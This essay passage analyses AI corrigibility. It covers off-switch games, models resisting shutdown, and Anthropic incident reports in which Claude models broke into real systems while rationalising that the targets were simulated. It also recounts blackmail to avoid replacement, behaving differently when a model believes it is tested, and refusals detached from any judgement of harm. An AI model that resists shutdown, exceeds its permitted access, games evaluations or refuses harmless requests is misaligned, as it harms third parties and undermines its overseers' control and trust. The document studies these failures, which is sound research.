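In the off-switch game, the machine can learn about the person's wishes only by waiting for her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a machine with other sources of information might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed this possibility into a general objection, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference. An uncertain machine defers because people know something it does not. Once it has learned everything it can from them, it has no reason to defer. Because it can predict this, it already has a reason to resist being switched off.

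In the worked example, the machine can prefer to block the switch even when it is very unsure what the person wants. Suppose it could block the switch, study her old messages and reach a conclusion that is wrong only 3 per cent of the time. At p = 0.6, this plan is worth 10(0.6 − 0.03) = 5.7, compared with 5 for waiting for the fallible person. The machine would therefore give up as much as 0.7 in value to keep her from the switch. It would still listen to her, but as one adviser among others.

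*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* gives a similar example, in which a machine has narrowed down what people want to either red paperclips or yellow staples. If it guesses, or makes some of each, it can expect to achieve half of the possible value. If people would achieve more than half without it, the machine should let them switch it off. But it could also refuse, find out which of the two they want, and achieve the full value.

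Stuart Russell, one of Hadfield-Menell's co-authors, replied to Yudkowsky in the same essay that watching and learning is itself an act, so the machine should ask permission for it unless the act is certain to be harmless. This follows from the theorem if the person never errs, but with a fallible person the machine may do better without asking, as the example shows. Russell's more important reply was that the machine ends up with a terrible goal only if its designers gave the true human preferences a probability of zero at the start. Otherwise, evidence can still lead the machine to those preferences.

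Yudkowsky answered that the machine stops learning when it expects no further evidence to be worth gathering, even if it is still uncertain. He thinks any learning rule people now know how to write would leave it, at that point, with a goal far from what they want. The essay concludes that the disagreement depends on whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nothing can correct.

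### Confident and mistaken

If a machine knows what people want, letting it act seems harmless. If it refused to be switched off, it would only be stopping them from making a mistake. Russell extended the point to small errors, arguing that a machine whose goal gives people at least 99.9 per cent of the value they could have had would probably still serve them far better than they could serve themselves. That is right if the 99.9 per cent measures results. But a goal that covers 999 of the thousand things people need is also 99.9 per cent correct, and it could produce terrible results if the one it leaves out is breathable air.

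The reply can be tested on two machines that both put the probability that people want an act at 0.95. The first is well calibrated, so people want 95 out of a hundred such acts. The second is mistaken, and people want only 30. Both calculate that acting is worth 9 and waiting for the fallible person is worth 8.5, so both act. On average, the first earns 9 and the second loses 4, when waiting would have earned the second 2. The reply is true of the first machine, but it doesn't help anyone tell which machine they have, because machines with the same confidence act the same way however accurate they are.

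The confident machine may still act after the person tells it to stop. By Bayes' rule, her objection lowers the probability that she wants the act from 0.95 to 0.095/(0.095 + 0.045), or about 0.68. The machine therefore thinks she is more likely to be mistaken than it is, and it still estimates the value of acting at about 3.6. A second objection lowers the probability to 0.19 and the machine stops, provided it treats the two objections as independent. This supports Russell, because evidence can correct initial overconfidence. But if the machine believes that her first objection came from a fixed misunderstanding, hearing it again gives the machine no new evidence.

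Carey (2017) showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a single programming error can have the same effect. In his example, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The machine can take a safe route that is worth 1 to the person, or a risky one that is worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50. One machine in ten has a sign error and calculates the risky route as 2 + 52θ, getting either 2 or 54. Because both figures are higher than 1, the faulty machine takes the risky route whatever she tells it. The 5 per cent of cases that combine the fault with θ = 1 lower her average outcome by 2.5, which is more than the most she could gain, so she would do better not to use such machines at all.

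Letting her command the machine to shut down doesn't help. Her command is evidence about θ, but under the faulty formula shutting down is the worse choice for either value of θ. The machine may even have the correct value of θ. Its error is in the rule that connects θ to what is good for her, and it treats nothing she does as evidence about that rule. Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same problem.

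A test of the machine's predictions may miss an error like this. Carey describes a machine that fails to distinguish a better action from a worse one. It repeatedly observes the person choosing the better action and records each choice as a successful prediction, but when it acts itself, it performs the worse action. If the better action were shutting down, the machine could ignore the person's instructions forever while its model appeared perfectly accurate.

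Whether a person can correct a machine also depends on how it interprets her behaviour. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe a person and a robot building one of two shapes out of blocks. At one point she can place a block on top or at the side. If she wants shape A, only the side makes sense. If she wants shape B, either will do. A robot that assumes she acts as if she were alone therefore finds a side block twice as likely under A as under B. Seeing one raises its probability for A from b to 2b/(1 + b). When b is 0.3, the new probability is only 0.46, so the robot goes on to build B. Whenever b is below a third, nothing she can do at that point will stop the robot from building B.

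The same move can correct the robot if it takes her actions as deliberate signals. Someone who wanted B would have put the block on top, because that would leave no doubt, so the robot can infer from a block at the side that she wants A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works in games where such reasoning gives each goal an action that identifies it. Critics have objected that real people may not choose their actions to teach a robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot at least becomes more responsive to what people do, whether or not they meant it as a signal.

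Wrong assumptions about people also made assistants less useful in *AssistanceZero* (2025), which trained them to help build structures in a game. The researchers trained one assistant with each of eight simulated people, then tested every assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with simulated people who played as well as they could performed worst, which the researchers attribute to the assumption that people are rational. Because the tests also used simulated people, they show that the assumption matters, but not how much less useful it would make an assistant to a real user.

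*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a more basic objection. A machine in an assistance game is uncertain which utility function a person has, but it assumes she has one. People change their minds, want things but not their consequences, and choose differently when an option is renamed. If there is no settled answer about what someone wants, more evidence can make the machine more confident without making it more correct. The objection is strongest for large questions about how someone's life should go. It is weaker for questions such as whether a user wants her typing errors fixed, which usually have an answer.

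### When each side knows something the other does not

A machine might know exactly what a person wants and still need her help, because she knows something about the world that it doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mentioned this in a footnote. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) modeled it in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, where neither side sees the whole situation. In their model, the person is perfectly rational, both sides want the same outcome and asking carries no penalty, yet the best plan for both of them sometimes has the machine act without asking.

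In their main example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has some code that works on just one of them, and only the assistant knows which. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Her computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
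| Her computer runs 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she learns nothing about the code from being asked. On version 1.0 she expects an average of −1 from running it and says no, and on version 2.0 she expects an average of +2 and says yes. The average over all four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs the older code at once and asks only about the newer code, she knows which code it has when it asks, so she can refuse it on 1.0 and accept it on 2.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

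Garber and colleagues proved that always asking is one of the best plans if the user knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, and that never asking is one of the best plans if the assistant knows everything relevant that the user knows. Between these extremes, giving the user more information can make the best assistant ask less. In a variant with three versions of the system, a user who sees only the first digit of the version number does best with an assistant that always asks. If she can see the whole number, the best assistant asks about one kind of code and runs the other without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Letting the assistant send her one more message before it acts can also make it ask less. So a true belief about how much the user knows might be enough to make an assistant stop asking.

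In these examples, the assistant that acts alone serves the user better. Garber and colleagues warn that the payoffs may leave out some of what the user cares about, and that they do not know how often such cases arise in practice. Still, their result makes it harder to treat every unasked act as a sign of bad goals. *Human Control* (2023), by Carey and Everitt, examines the reverse question of when an assistance-game machine is sure to shut down if an attentive person would want it to. Their proof requires that the machine control its own shutdown, that the person never ask for shutdown needlessly, and that the machine know her hidden values and everything she observes, in which case it would hardly need her to tell it anything.

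### Deference without uncertainty

Some researchers have concluded that deference should not depend on the machine's doubts about what people want. Carey proposes a small, carefully checked module that shuts the machine down on command, whatever the rest of the system believes. In his example, this lets the person order the safe route and then a shutdown. A sound machine takes the safe route and earns 1, while a faulty one starts down the risky route and shuts down, earning 0. The average is 0.9. But if the faulty machine can bypass the point where the command takes effect, it will, and the losses return.

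Rewarding the machine for shutting down causes other problems. If the reward is large, machines without the fault shut down too, and the person gets nothing. If it exactly matches what the machine expected to gain by continuing, the machine lets her use the button when avoiding it would lose even a little reward, but not when avoiding it would gain a little.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) returns to the game of Garber and colleagues and gives the assistant a small set of extra utilities. One part of the construction checks whether the off switch still works, meaning that the assistant ends up off if it waits and the person says "off". The paper proves that, in a one-step version of the game, such utilities can guarantee corrigibility, the assistant's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences,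 and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) attaches a shutdown instruction to every act, so that the machine receives the person's command along with her preferences. Non-Archimedean utilities let one consideration outrank any amount of another.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when asked. The dog would rather eat it than not, but once his owner has asked him to drop it, he prefers to drop it. He need not believe that she knows better. An assistant with a similar preference would keep deferring however sure it became of what people wanted. In the worked example, always waiting lowers the score by half a point per decision if the machine's confidence of 0.95 is justified, and raises it by 6 points if people want only 30 acts in a hundred. The possible loss is small compared with the possible gain, but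 Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem can greatly reduce a system's performance, so the loss may be larger outside the example.

### Two beliefs behind one helpful act

In an assistance game, the assistant's final goal is the person's satisfaction. An actual assistant might want that only as a means to something else. Suppose the assistant with the board report wants to stay in service and believes that satisfied users will keep it there. Its help then depends on both its belief about what the user wants and its belief that satisfying her will help keep it in service.

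Suppose an assistant wants to stay in service, and satisfying a user is worth m to that goal. The assistant believes she wants either a rewrite, with probability p, or just the typing errors fixed. A rewrite takes effort worth 3 and fixing the errors takes effort worth 1, so the net value is mp − 3 for rewriting and m(1 − p) − 1 for fixing. When m is 10, the assistant rewrites at p = 0.9 (6 against 0) and fixes the errors at p = 0.1 (8 against −2), so correcting its belief about what she wants changes how it helps. If it learns instead that her satisfaction has no effect on whether it stays in service, m falls to 0. Both jobs are then worth less than doing nothing, whatever p is, so the assistant stops helping and no longer has a reason to ask her what she wants.

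A machine's belief that satisfying people serves its goal can also be true at first and later become false. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes a hypothetical machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It needs people to tell it the colour, and once they say red, it kills them all and starts making red paperclips. Its questions looked like deference, but they only served a goal that people would have hated, and learning more about their wishes brought the disaster closer.

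There is some evidence that a language model's beliefs about what users want affect how it treats them. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026), Cheng and colleagues studied sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. They found internal signals for what a model assumes a user wants, such as emotional support or an objective view, and altered those signals. This reduced social sycophancy about as well as steering against it directly, with less loss of performance. The effects on factual errors were weaker, perhaps because changing a model's assumptions about a user can't supply medical knowledge the model lacks. The study leaves open why the model gives users what it thinks they want.

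*Social Priors* (2026) repeated part of this work on 300 requests for advice, using a model and four versions of it altered to have different pictures of the people who use AI. In the original model, the belief that a user wanted validation correlated at 0.31 with how validating the reply was, which accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. Three of the altered versions showed correlations between 0.15 and 0.35. In the version that pictured users as antisocial, the correlation was −0.02, as one would expect if the model no longer saw any point in giving users what they want. But that version still validated users more when it believed they were right, with a correlation of 0.35 against 0.28 in the original, so it may have been responding to a different belief about them.

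Experiments on shutdown give indirect evidence about the other link. Thorstad discusses a study by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 found ways to keep answering in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them exactly how to comply. Telling them that a more capable system would replace them also worked, though a model that was finishing the problems to stay in service should have resisted harder on hearing that. The models' compliance fits better with the explanation that they had believed the user wanted the problems finished,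 and that the clearer instructions corrected this belief.

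## Avoiding an act because it is believed harmful

Beliefs about harm mostly stop an assistant from acting, while beliefs about what people want mostly lead it to act. The ventilation assistant refuses to switch off the fans only because it believes that doing so would hurt someone, so it stops refusing once it believes that the laboratory is empty, even if a bad argument convinced it. It may even have come up with that argument itself in order to get on with the job.

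Such a refusal usually rests on several beliefs. Here the assistant must believe that the building is real and not part of a training exercise, that someone is in the laboratory, and that this person has not agreed to take part in a test of the air supply. If it becomes certain that any one of these beliefs is false, it has no reason to refuse. Doubt has much less effect when the possible harm is great. Suppose the assistant gives the three beliefs probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.25, each assuming that the ones before it are true. The probability that it would hurt someone who had not agreed is 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.02, and with the utilities used earlier, switching off the fans is worth 1 − 100 × 0.02 = −1. The assistant should still refuse, although it thinks each belief is more likely false than true. If it switches off the fans, either it has become almost certain that nobody is at risk,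 or it cares less about hurting people than these utilities assume.

### Real targets in a simulated exercise

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had to decide between these explanations in 2026, when it discovered that some of its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gave a first account in July, and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) revised it in September.

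The tests, built by an outside company called Irregular, were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional organisation's network. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, and set no limits on where the models could look. Because of a configuration error, the models did have internet access. They also ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released models, which is normal in such tests.

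Anthropic searched for such cases after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident among them, from January. Anthropic reported in September that it had then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The four incidents comprised seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

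In four of the seven runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, whose name nearly matched the fictional target's. It found the company after getting nowhere with the intended target. In all four runs it recognised that the company was real but did not stop for that reason. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers later paused one of these runs at various points and asked what the system was, the model gave an average probability of 25 per cent that the system belonged to a real company with no connection to the exercise. The ventilation assistant, by contrast, treated a 1 per cent chance of hurting someone as enough to outweigh any benefit from the act.

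Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and it used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Early in the run, it had noted that, on the real internet, this would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then reasoned that the internet was simulated, partly because it did not recognise the authorities that issued the security certificates and partly because the systems' date was in 2026. When automated scanners began to install its software, it mistook them for scripted actors in the exercise.

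An internal research model tested at length whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrongly concluded that this internet was a replica. The model broke into an unrelated company's system, believing the system was a target meant for another competitor. It later recognised the company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the exercise, but the command didn't work, and seven later attempts also failed. It then entered a third party's machine, believing it was part of the exercise. Only about 1 per cent of its recorded thoughts mentioned that it might be attacking someone unrelated.

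### Replaying the incidents with different evidence

In July Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the test). On this view, the models attacked real systems because they held a false belief that the prompts had encouraged. Anthropic also observed that, of the three models it had studied by then, only the newest stopped without prompting. This would fit a trend towards better behaviour in more advanced models, but Anthropic warned against concluding much from three incidents.

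For its September account, Anthropic re-examined three of the incidents. The researchers cut a transcript at a chosen point, edited the evidence or the model's reasoning, and let the model continue from there many times.

| Model | Change to the transcript | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | None | Acted against the real company in about 69% of replays |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | About 67% |
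| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | About 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the target was real | Said that it might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but went ahead about as often as before (45%) |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the target was live on the public internet | Never used its original route, though in 22% it looked for a simulated alternative |
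| Research model | None | Stopped within ten actions in 5.5% |
| Research model | A fictional name in place of the real company's | 0% |
| Research model | A thought asserting that the target was real | 100% |

Whether Opus 4.7 held back depended on whether it believed it had permission. It already knew the company was real, so more evidence of that changed nothing, but evidence that it lacked permission mostly stopped it. It had not thought to ask itself whether it had permission. When the researchers asked, it said yes three times out of four, but when they asked who had given permission, it admitted every time that nobody had.

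The research model's behavior is less reassuring than it seemed in July. The model stopped because it believed the target was real, since it never stopped when the name was fictional. But the evidence that stopped it in the original run did so in only about one replay in eighteen. When the researchers gave it a way to abandon the exercise without penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing its target, so it may have kept going partly because it had no permitted way to give up.

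Mythos 5 is harder to interpret. It kept going when the target looked real but gave up its plan when a line of text confirmed that it was, so it was not indifferent to harm. It may have needed to be very confident that the harm was real before it would stop. Suppose an agent values finishing the exercise at b and avoiding the harm at H. If it believes the harm has probability q, it should proceed as long as b − qH is positive. If it stops only when q passes 0.9, then H is only about 1.1 times b, so it treats harm to strangers as barely worse than failing the exercise. This interpretation assumes that the model believed what it said about what was real, which Anthropic came to doubt.

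One reason for doubt was a comparison with fresh copies of Mythos 5. When shown each piece of evidence from the run separately, the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. In the run itself, the model clearly said that the systems were real after only about 1 in 100 of its actions. This gap exaggerates the bias, because the copies had not read the prompt, which said the model had no internet access and so gave it some reason to take a realistic website for an imitation. Many of Anthropic's training environments are also simulations, so the assumption would usually have been right in the past.

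Neither point explains how Mythos 5's answers changed during the run. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged possible effects on the real world in about 88 per cent of its answers to questions the researchers inserted. By action 250, out of nearly 1,900, the figure had fallen to around 15 per cent, although the evidence that the internet was real had only grown. In one exchange the model put the probability that its target was real at 5 per cent. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead, it replied that the figure had been a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent at most. Under the ventilation assistant's utilities, an act with a 5 per cent chance of harm is worth −4 and one with a 1 per cent chance is worth 0. Mythos 5 resolved the conflict between its estimate and its conduct by changing the estimate. In cases where the researchers challenged it after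 it had admitted some chance of harm, it withdrew the admission 56 per cent of the time and stopped or limited what it was doing 7 per cent of the time.

Anthropic concluded that in July it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed based on what they said. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way favours continuing, and to recklessness, in which a model is willing to pursue the task even when this could do harm. It still found no sign that any model had pursued a goal beyond the exercise.

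This interpretation has limits, several of which Anthropic points out. Other language models graded most of the results. The edited transcripts could not reproduce the original conditions exactly, and in some replays the model may partly have been continuing harmful behaviour from earlier in the transcript. Tools for reading the model's internal states gave weak signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not express, but those tools can produce false information. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. The company was also judging its own product, though it has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, wide access to investigate the same incidents.

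### Attacking people it said it would harm

In another incident in July, this time during a test by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 attacked a real open-source software project and tried to deceive its maintainer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. According to AISI (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

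Anthropic replayed this incident too. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays without a warning, and in 13 per cent when researchers had edited its notes beforehand to warn that it could harm real people. Once the attack was under way, explicit evidence that the developers were real had almost no effect, with the model giving up in 5 per cent of replays instead of 2. Its behaviour was not typical. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that three other models began the attack in between 0 and 13 per cent of replays.

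A belief about harm can therefore restrain this model, but much more easily before it starts than afterwards. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated AISI's test as a simulation and found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results. An agent that wanted to avoid harm above almost everything else, and that believed its own answer, would not have attacked. So either the answer did not express the belief that was guiding the model's actions, or the model believed it but did not care enough about the harm to refrain.

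### When the model thinks it is a test

In the cyber incidents, a belief that nothing was real removed a reason for restraint. Other experiments suggest that the same belief can make a model more restrained. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) placed models in a fictional company where they could blackmail an executive who was about to have them replaced. In one version, the prompt asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test or a real situation. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5 per cent of the runs where it said it was in a test.

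After the incidents, Anthropic ran a simulated version of the hacking exercise. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1, both later models. In every harmful run, the model had said that at least part of its surroundings was fake. Sometimes it accepted that the computer systems were real but decided that the people were bots.

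"This is a test" can support either conclusion because it bears on two different concerns. It implies that the act hurts nobody, which matters to an agent that cares about people. It also implies that someone is watching and will judge what the agent does, which matters to an agent that cares about the judgement. (A model that complies because it thinks it is in training may be relying on a similar belief.) Let t be the probability the agent gives to being in a test, b what it gains from the act, H the weight it gives to harming real people and J the weight it gives to a bad verdict from whoever runs the test. If the act is certain to do harm outside a test and certain to earn a bad verdict inside one, then

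V(act) = b − (1 − t)H − tJ = b − H + t(H − J).

A stronger belief that it is a test makes the act more attractive if H is greater than J and less attractive if H is less than J. The table uses invented values, with b = 1 throughout.

| What the agent cares about | Value of the act at t = 0.05 | Value of the act at t = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to people (H = 100, J = 0) | −94 | 0.5 |
| The verdict (H = 0, J = 4) | 0.8 | −2.98 |
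| Both (H = 100, J = 4) | −94.2 | −3.48 |
| Never doing such a thing, real or not (a fixed loss of 100) | −99 | −99 |

An agent that cares only about harm to people behaves worse when it is nearly certain of being in a test. An agent that cares only about the test's verdict behaves well in the test and badly outside it. The second agent is more dangerous because testers would see only its good behaviour.

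J also depends on the kind of test. A model that suspects the blackmail story is a test will probably guess that the examiner wants to see whether it resorts to blackmail, so J is positive. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the examiner gives credit for breaking in, so J is negative and both concerns favour going ahead. This difference alone may explain why the same belief accompanied opposite behaviour in the two experiments, even if the models had the same goals.

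The figures from Lynch and colleagues are also weaker evidence about cause than the replays, because the researchers sorted the runs by what the model had said rather than assigning a belief to each run. A model already inclined towards blackmail might be less likely to remark that it was in a test, or some detail in its reasoning might have led it both to suspect a test and to avoid blackmail.

Anthropic says it wants the belief to make no difference. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the recommendation in Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, that it "behave as if the consequences may be real". This could work by keeping t well below 1 or by giving the model a motive like the one in the last row of the table. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts from a later model, Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found internal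 signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been. Under the formula above, they could be either, depending on H and J.

### Refusing without judging that anything is harmful

The argument so far has assumed that restraint follows from a judgement of harm. A language model might instead refuse a request because it resembles others the model has learned to refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for internal representations of harmfulness and refusal in three fairly small open models, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.

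The researchers recorded each model's internal activity at the end of the user's request and again at the end of the fixed text that separates the request from the reply. Activity at the first point mainly distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, while activity at the second mainly distinguished requests the model would refuse from those it would accept. When a model wrongly accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one, its activity at the first point still usually reflected whether the request was harmful. A model may therefore refuse to explain how to "kill" the lights in a room even though, by this measure, it has correctly registered that the request is harmless.

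The researchers then pushed the activity directly towards the pattern for harmful requests. This made Llama 3 refuse up to 94 per cent of harmless requests, so a judgement of harm can produce a refusal. In the other two models, it worked much less well than pushing the activity towards the pattern for refusal. To separate the two effects, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, the push towards harmfulness began to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly". The push towards refusal generally left the answer at "No", so it made the model more likely to refuse without changing its judgement of harm.

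If the same is true of current models, correcting their beliefs about harm would not change some refusals, because those refusals never depended on such beliefs. Explaining that the request is harmless might help the user who wants the lights off only if the new wording happened not to trigger the refusal. However, the evidence comes from older models answering single requests, and the internal pattern may track which requests sound dangerous rather than a belief that someone would get hurt. A model could recognise a question about poison as the dangerous kind without having any view about what this user would do with the answer.

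### Verdicts that outlast the harm

People also condemn acts when they cannot point to any harm. In *Moral Dumbfounding*, Haidt, Bjorklund and Murphy (2000) interviewed students about several stories. The best known is about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who decide to sleep together once. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret, enjoy it and feel closer afterwards. Most of the students said this was wrong. Many cited harms, such as the risk of a child with birth defects or damage to the siblings' relationship, and the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled these out. Students then often dropped the reason but still said the act was wrong, and some admitted they could not explain why.

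If people had derived their verdict from a belief about harm, it should have weakened when the story removed the harm. Haidt and his colleagues took its persistence as a sign that the verdict came from an intuition and that people looked for reasons afterwards. On that reading, avoiding incest is closer to a terminal goal than a derived one, and people who cite birth defects are mistaken about their own motive.

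In *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) asked participants what they believed about the story, and many did not accept that the siblings would come to no harm. Someone can read that the relationship improved, doubt it, and still condemn the act because she expects harm. They also argued that a person who says incest is wrong in itself has given a reason, even if it isn't about harm.

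This reply is good, because testing whether a verdict depends on a belief requires changing the belief. But it does not fully settle the matter. Participants may have doubted the assurances because they had already condemned the act, much as Mythos 5 seems to have concluded that its targets were simulated because it was already attacking them. If so, their belief in harm depends on their verdict, and correcting the belief would do little to change the verdict.

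A reader can also accept the whole story and keep the verdict for a simpler reason. The siblings had to decide before they could know that they would not regret it. Driving drunk is wrong even if the driver gets home without hurting anyone. Similarly, the ventilation assistant was right to refuse when it estimated a 30 per cent chance of hurting someone, even if the laboratory was empty all along.

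## Why behaviour can continue after the belief is corrected

Some of the students who condemned Julie and Mark kept their verdict after giving up every harm they could name, and behaviour can likewise continue after the reasons for it are gone. Suppose the user with the board report has explained that she only wants her typing errors fixed. The assistant believes her but rewrites her next draft anyway. It may be acting on an old estimate of what rewriting is worth that it never revised. Training may have made rewriting a goal in itself. Or the assistant may hold the new belief in a form that doesn't affect its behaviour. The user sees the same unwanted rewrite in each case, but more experience would correct only the outdated estimate.

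### Stored values and recomputed values

Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, distinguishes reward from value. Reward is what a state is worth in itself, and value also includes the reward the agent expects later. A hungry rat gets no reward from pressing a lever, but pressing has a high value if it brings food.

An agent can arrive at such values in two ways. A model-based agent knows what each act leads to and works out the value when it has to choose. A model-free agent stores one number for each act in each situation, and adjusts the number a little whenever the result is better or worse than expected. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that the brain does both. They define the value of taking act a in state s as

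Q(s, a) = Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) × max_a′ Q(s′, a′).

T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the act leads to state s′, and "max" means that the agent takes the best available act there. At the end of the task, the value is the reward of the final state.

In a standard example, a rat presses a lever, a food pellet drops into a tray, and the rat goes to the tray and eats. A model-based rat reasons that pressing puts food in the tray, that going to the tray leads to eating, and that eating is worth 1, so pressing is worth 1. If the rat learns that the pellets make it ill, the value of eating falls to 0, and so does the value of pressing the next time the rat calculates it.

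A model-free rat has stored the value of 1 for pressing the lever, with no record of where that value came from. It can learn that the pellets are bad, and even refuse to eat them, while the value stays at 1. The value falls only when the rat presses again and the result is worse than it expected.

*Model-based decision making and model-free learning* (Drummond and Niv, 2024) gives the example of someone who hears that her usual route home is blocked. If she plans from a mental map, she can choose another route at once. If she relies on stored values, the news does not help, because each value is a single total of everything that normally follows a turning, with no record of how much of it depended on the blocked road.

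The same thing could happen to the assistant. Suppose it has stored 5.5 as the value of rewriting, which was correct when it was 90 per cent confident that the user wanted a rewrite. After each attempt it moves the number a tenth of the way towards the actual result. An unwanted rewrite scores −8, counting the effort, so the stored value drops to 4.15 after one of them, 0.86 after four and just below zero after five. The user told the assistant what she wanted before the first report, but it spoils five before it stops, while an assistant that recomputed the value would have spoiled none.

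### Rats that work for food they no longer want

Psychologists can tell which kind of value an animal is using by changing what the outcome is worth without retraining the act. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then paired the pellets with an injection that made the rats ill, until the rats ate fewer of them. When the lever became available again, these rats pressed it less than rats that had been made ill separately from the pellets. Pressing the lever had never made any rat ill, so the rats must have combined what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the pellets. Hume's man similarly stops longing for a fruit once he is convinced that it tastes bad.

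The test delivers no pellets. If it did, even a rat with stored values could learn from the unpleasant results and press less.

Rats do not always pass this test. Drummond and Niv report that rats still respond to the change after moderate training, perhaps four daily sessions, but after extensive training, such as 15 sessions, they keep pressing for food they no longer want. Psychologists call the first kind of behaviour goal-directed and the second habitual. People show both kinds. Someone who has moved house can plan a new way home from work, but may turn towards the old address while talking to a friend.

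Whether behaviour continues depends on more than practice. Rats that could press a lever for one food and work a second device for another remained sensitive to changes in the food's value even after extensive training. Balleine and colleagues trained rats to press a lever and then pull a chain to get food, and tested them when they were full. The rats kept pressing the lever but pulled the chain much less. Within a single routine, they apparently relied on a stored value for the lever press and a recomputed value for the chain pull.

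Brain damage can impair one of the two systems and leave the other working. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the forebrain, stayed goal-directed after training that would normally have produced a habit. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, at the front of the brain, behaved habitually even after only moderate training.

Daw and colleagues explain this pattern by supposing that the brain uses whichever estimate is less uncertain. Planning makes good use of limited experience, because one new fact about the food immediately affects the value of every act that leads to it. But each step of planning adds some error, so the estimate is less reliable for acts far from the reward. A stored value needs a lot of experience to become accurate, but the animal can then look it up without calculating. In simulations, a learner built on this principle became habitual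 with practice, except when the act was close to the reward or the task offered two acts and two foods.

On this account, habit is reasonable because it uses the estimate that has usually been more accurate. But the stored value's apparent reliability comes from past practice, and bad news about the food does not reduce it. The correction improves the planner's estimate while the planner is not in control. Daw and colleagues aimed to reproduce the general pattern, not the exact figures, and they admit that the evidence about closeness to the reward is less persuasive than the rest. In one of the experiments they cite, the effect was statistically significant only when the experimenters pooled several groups of rats.

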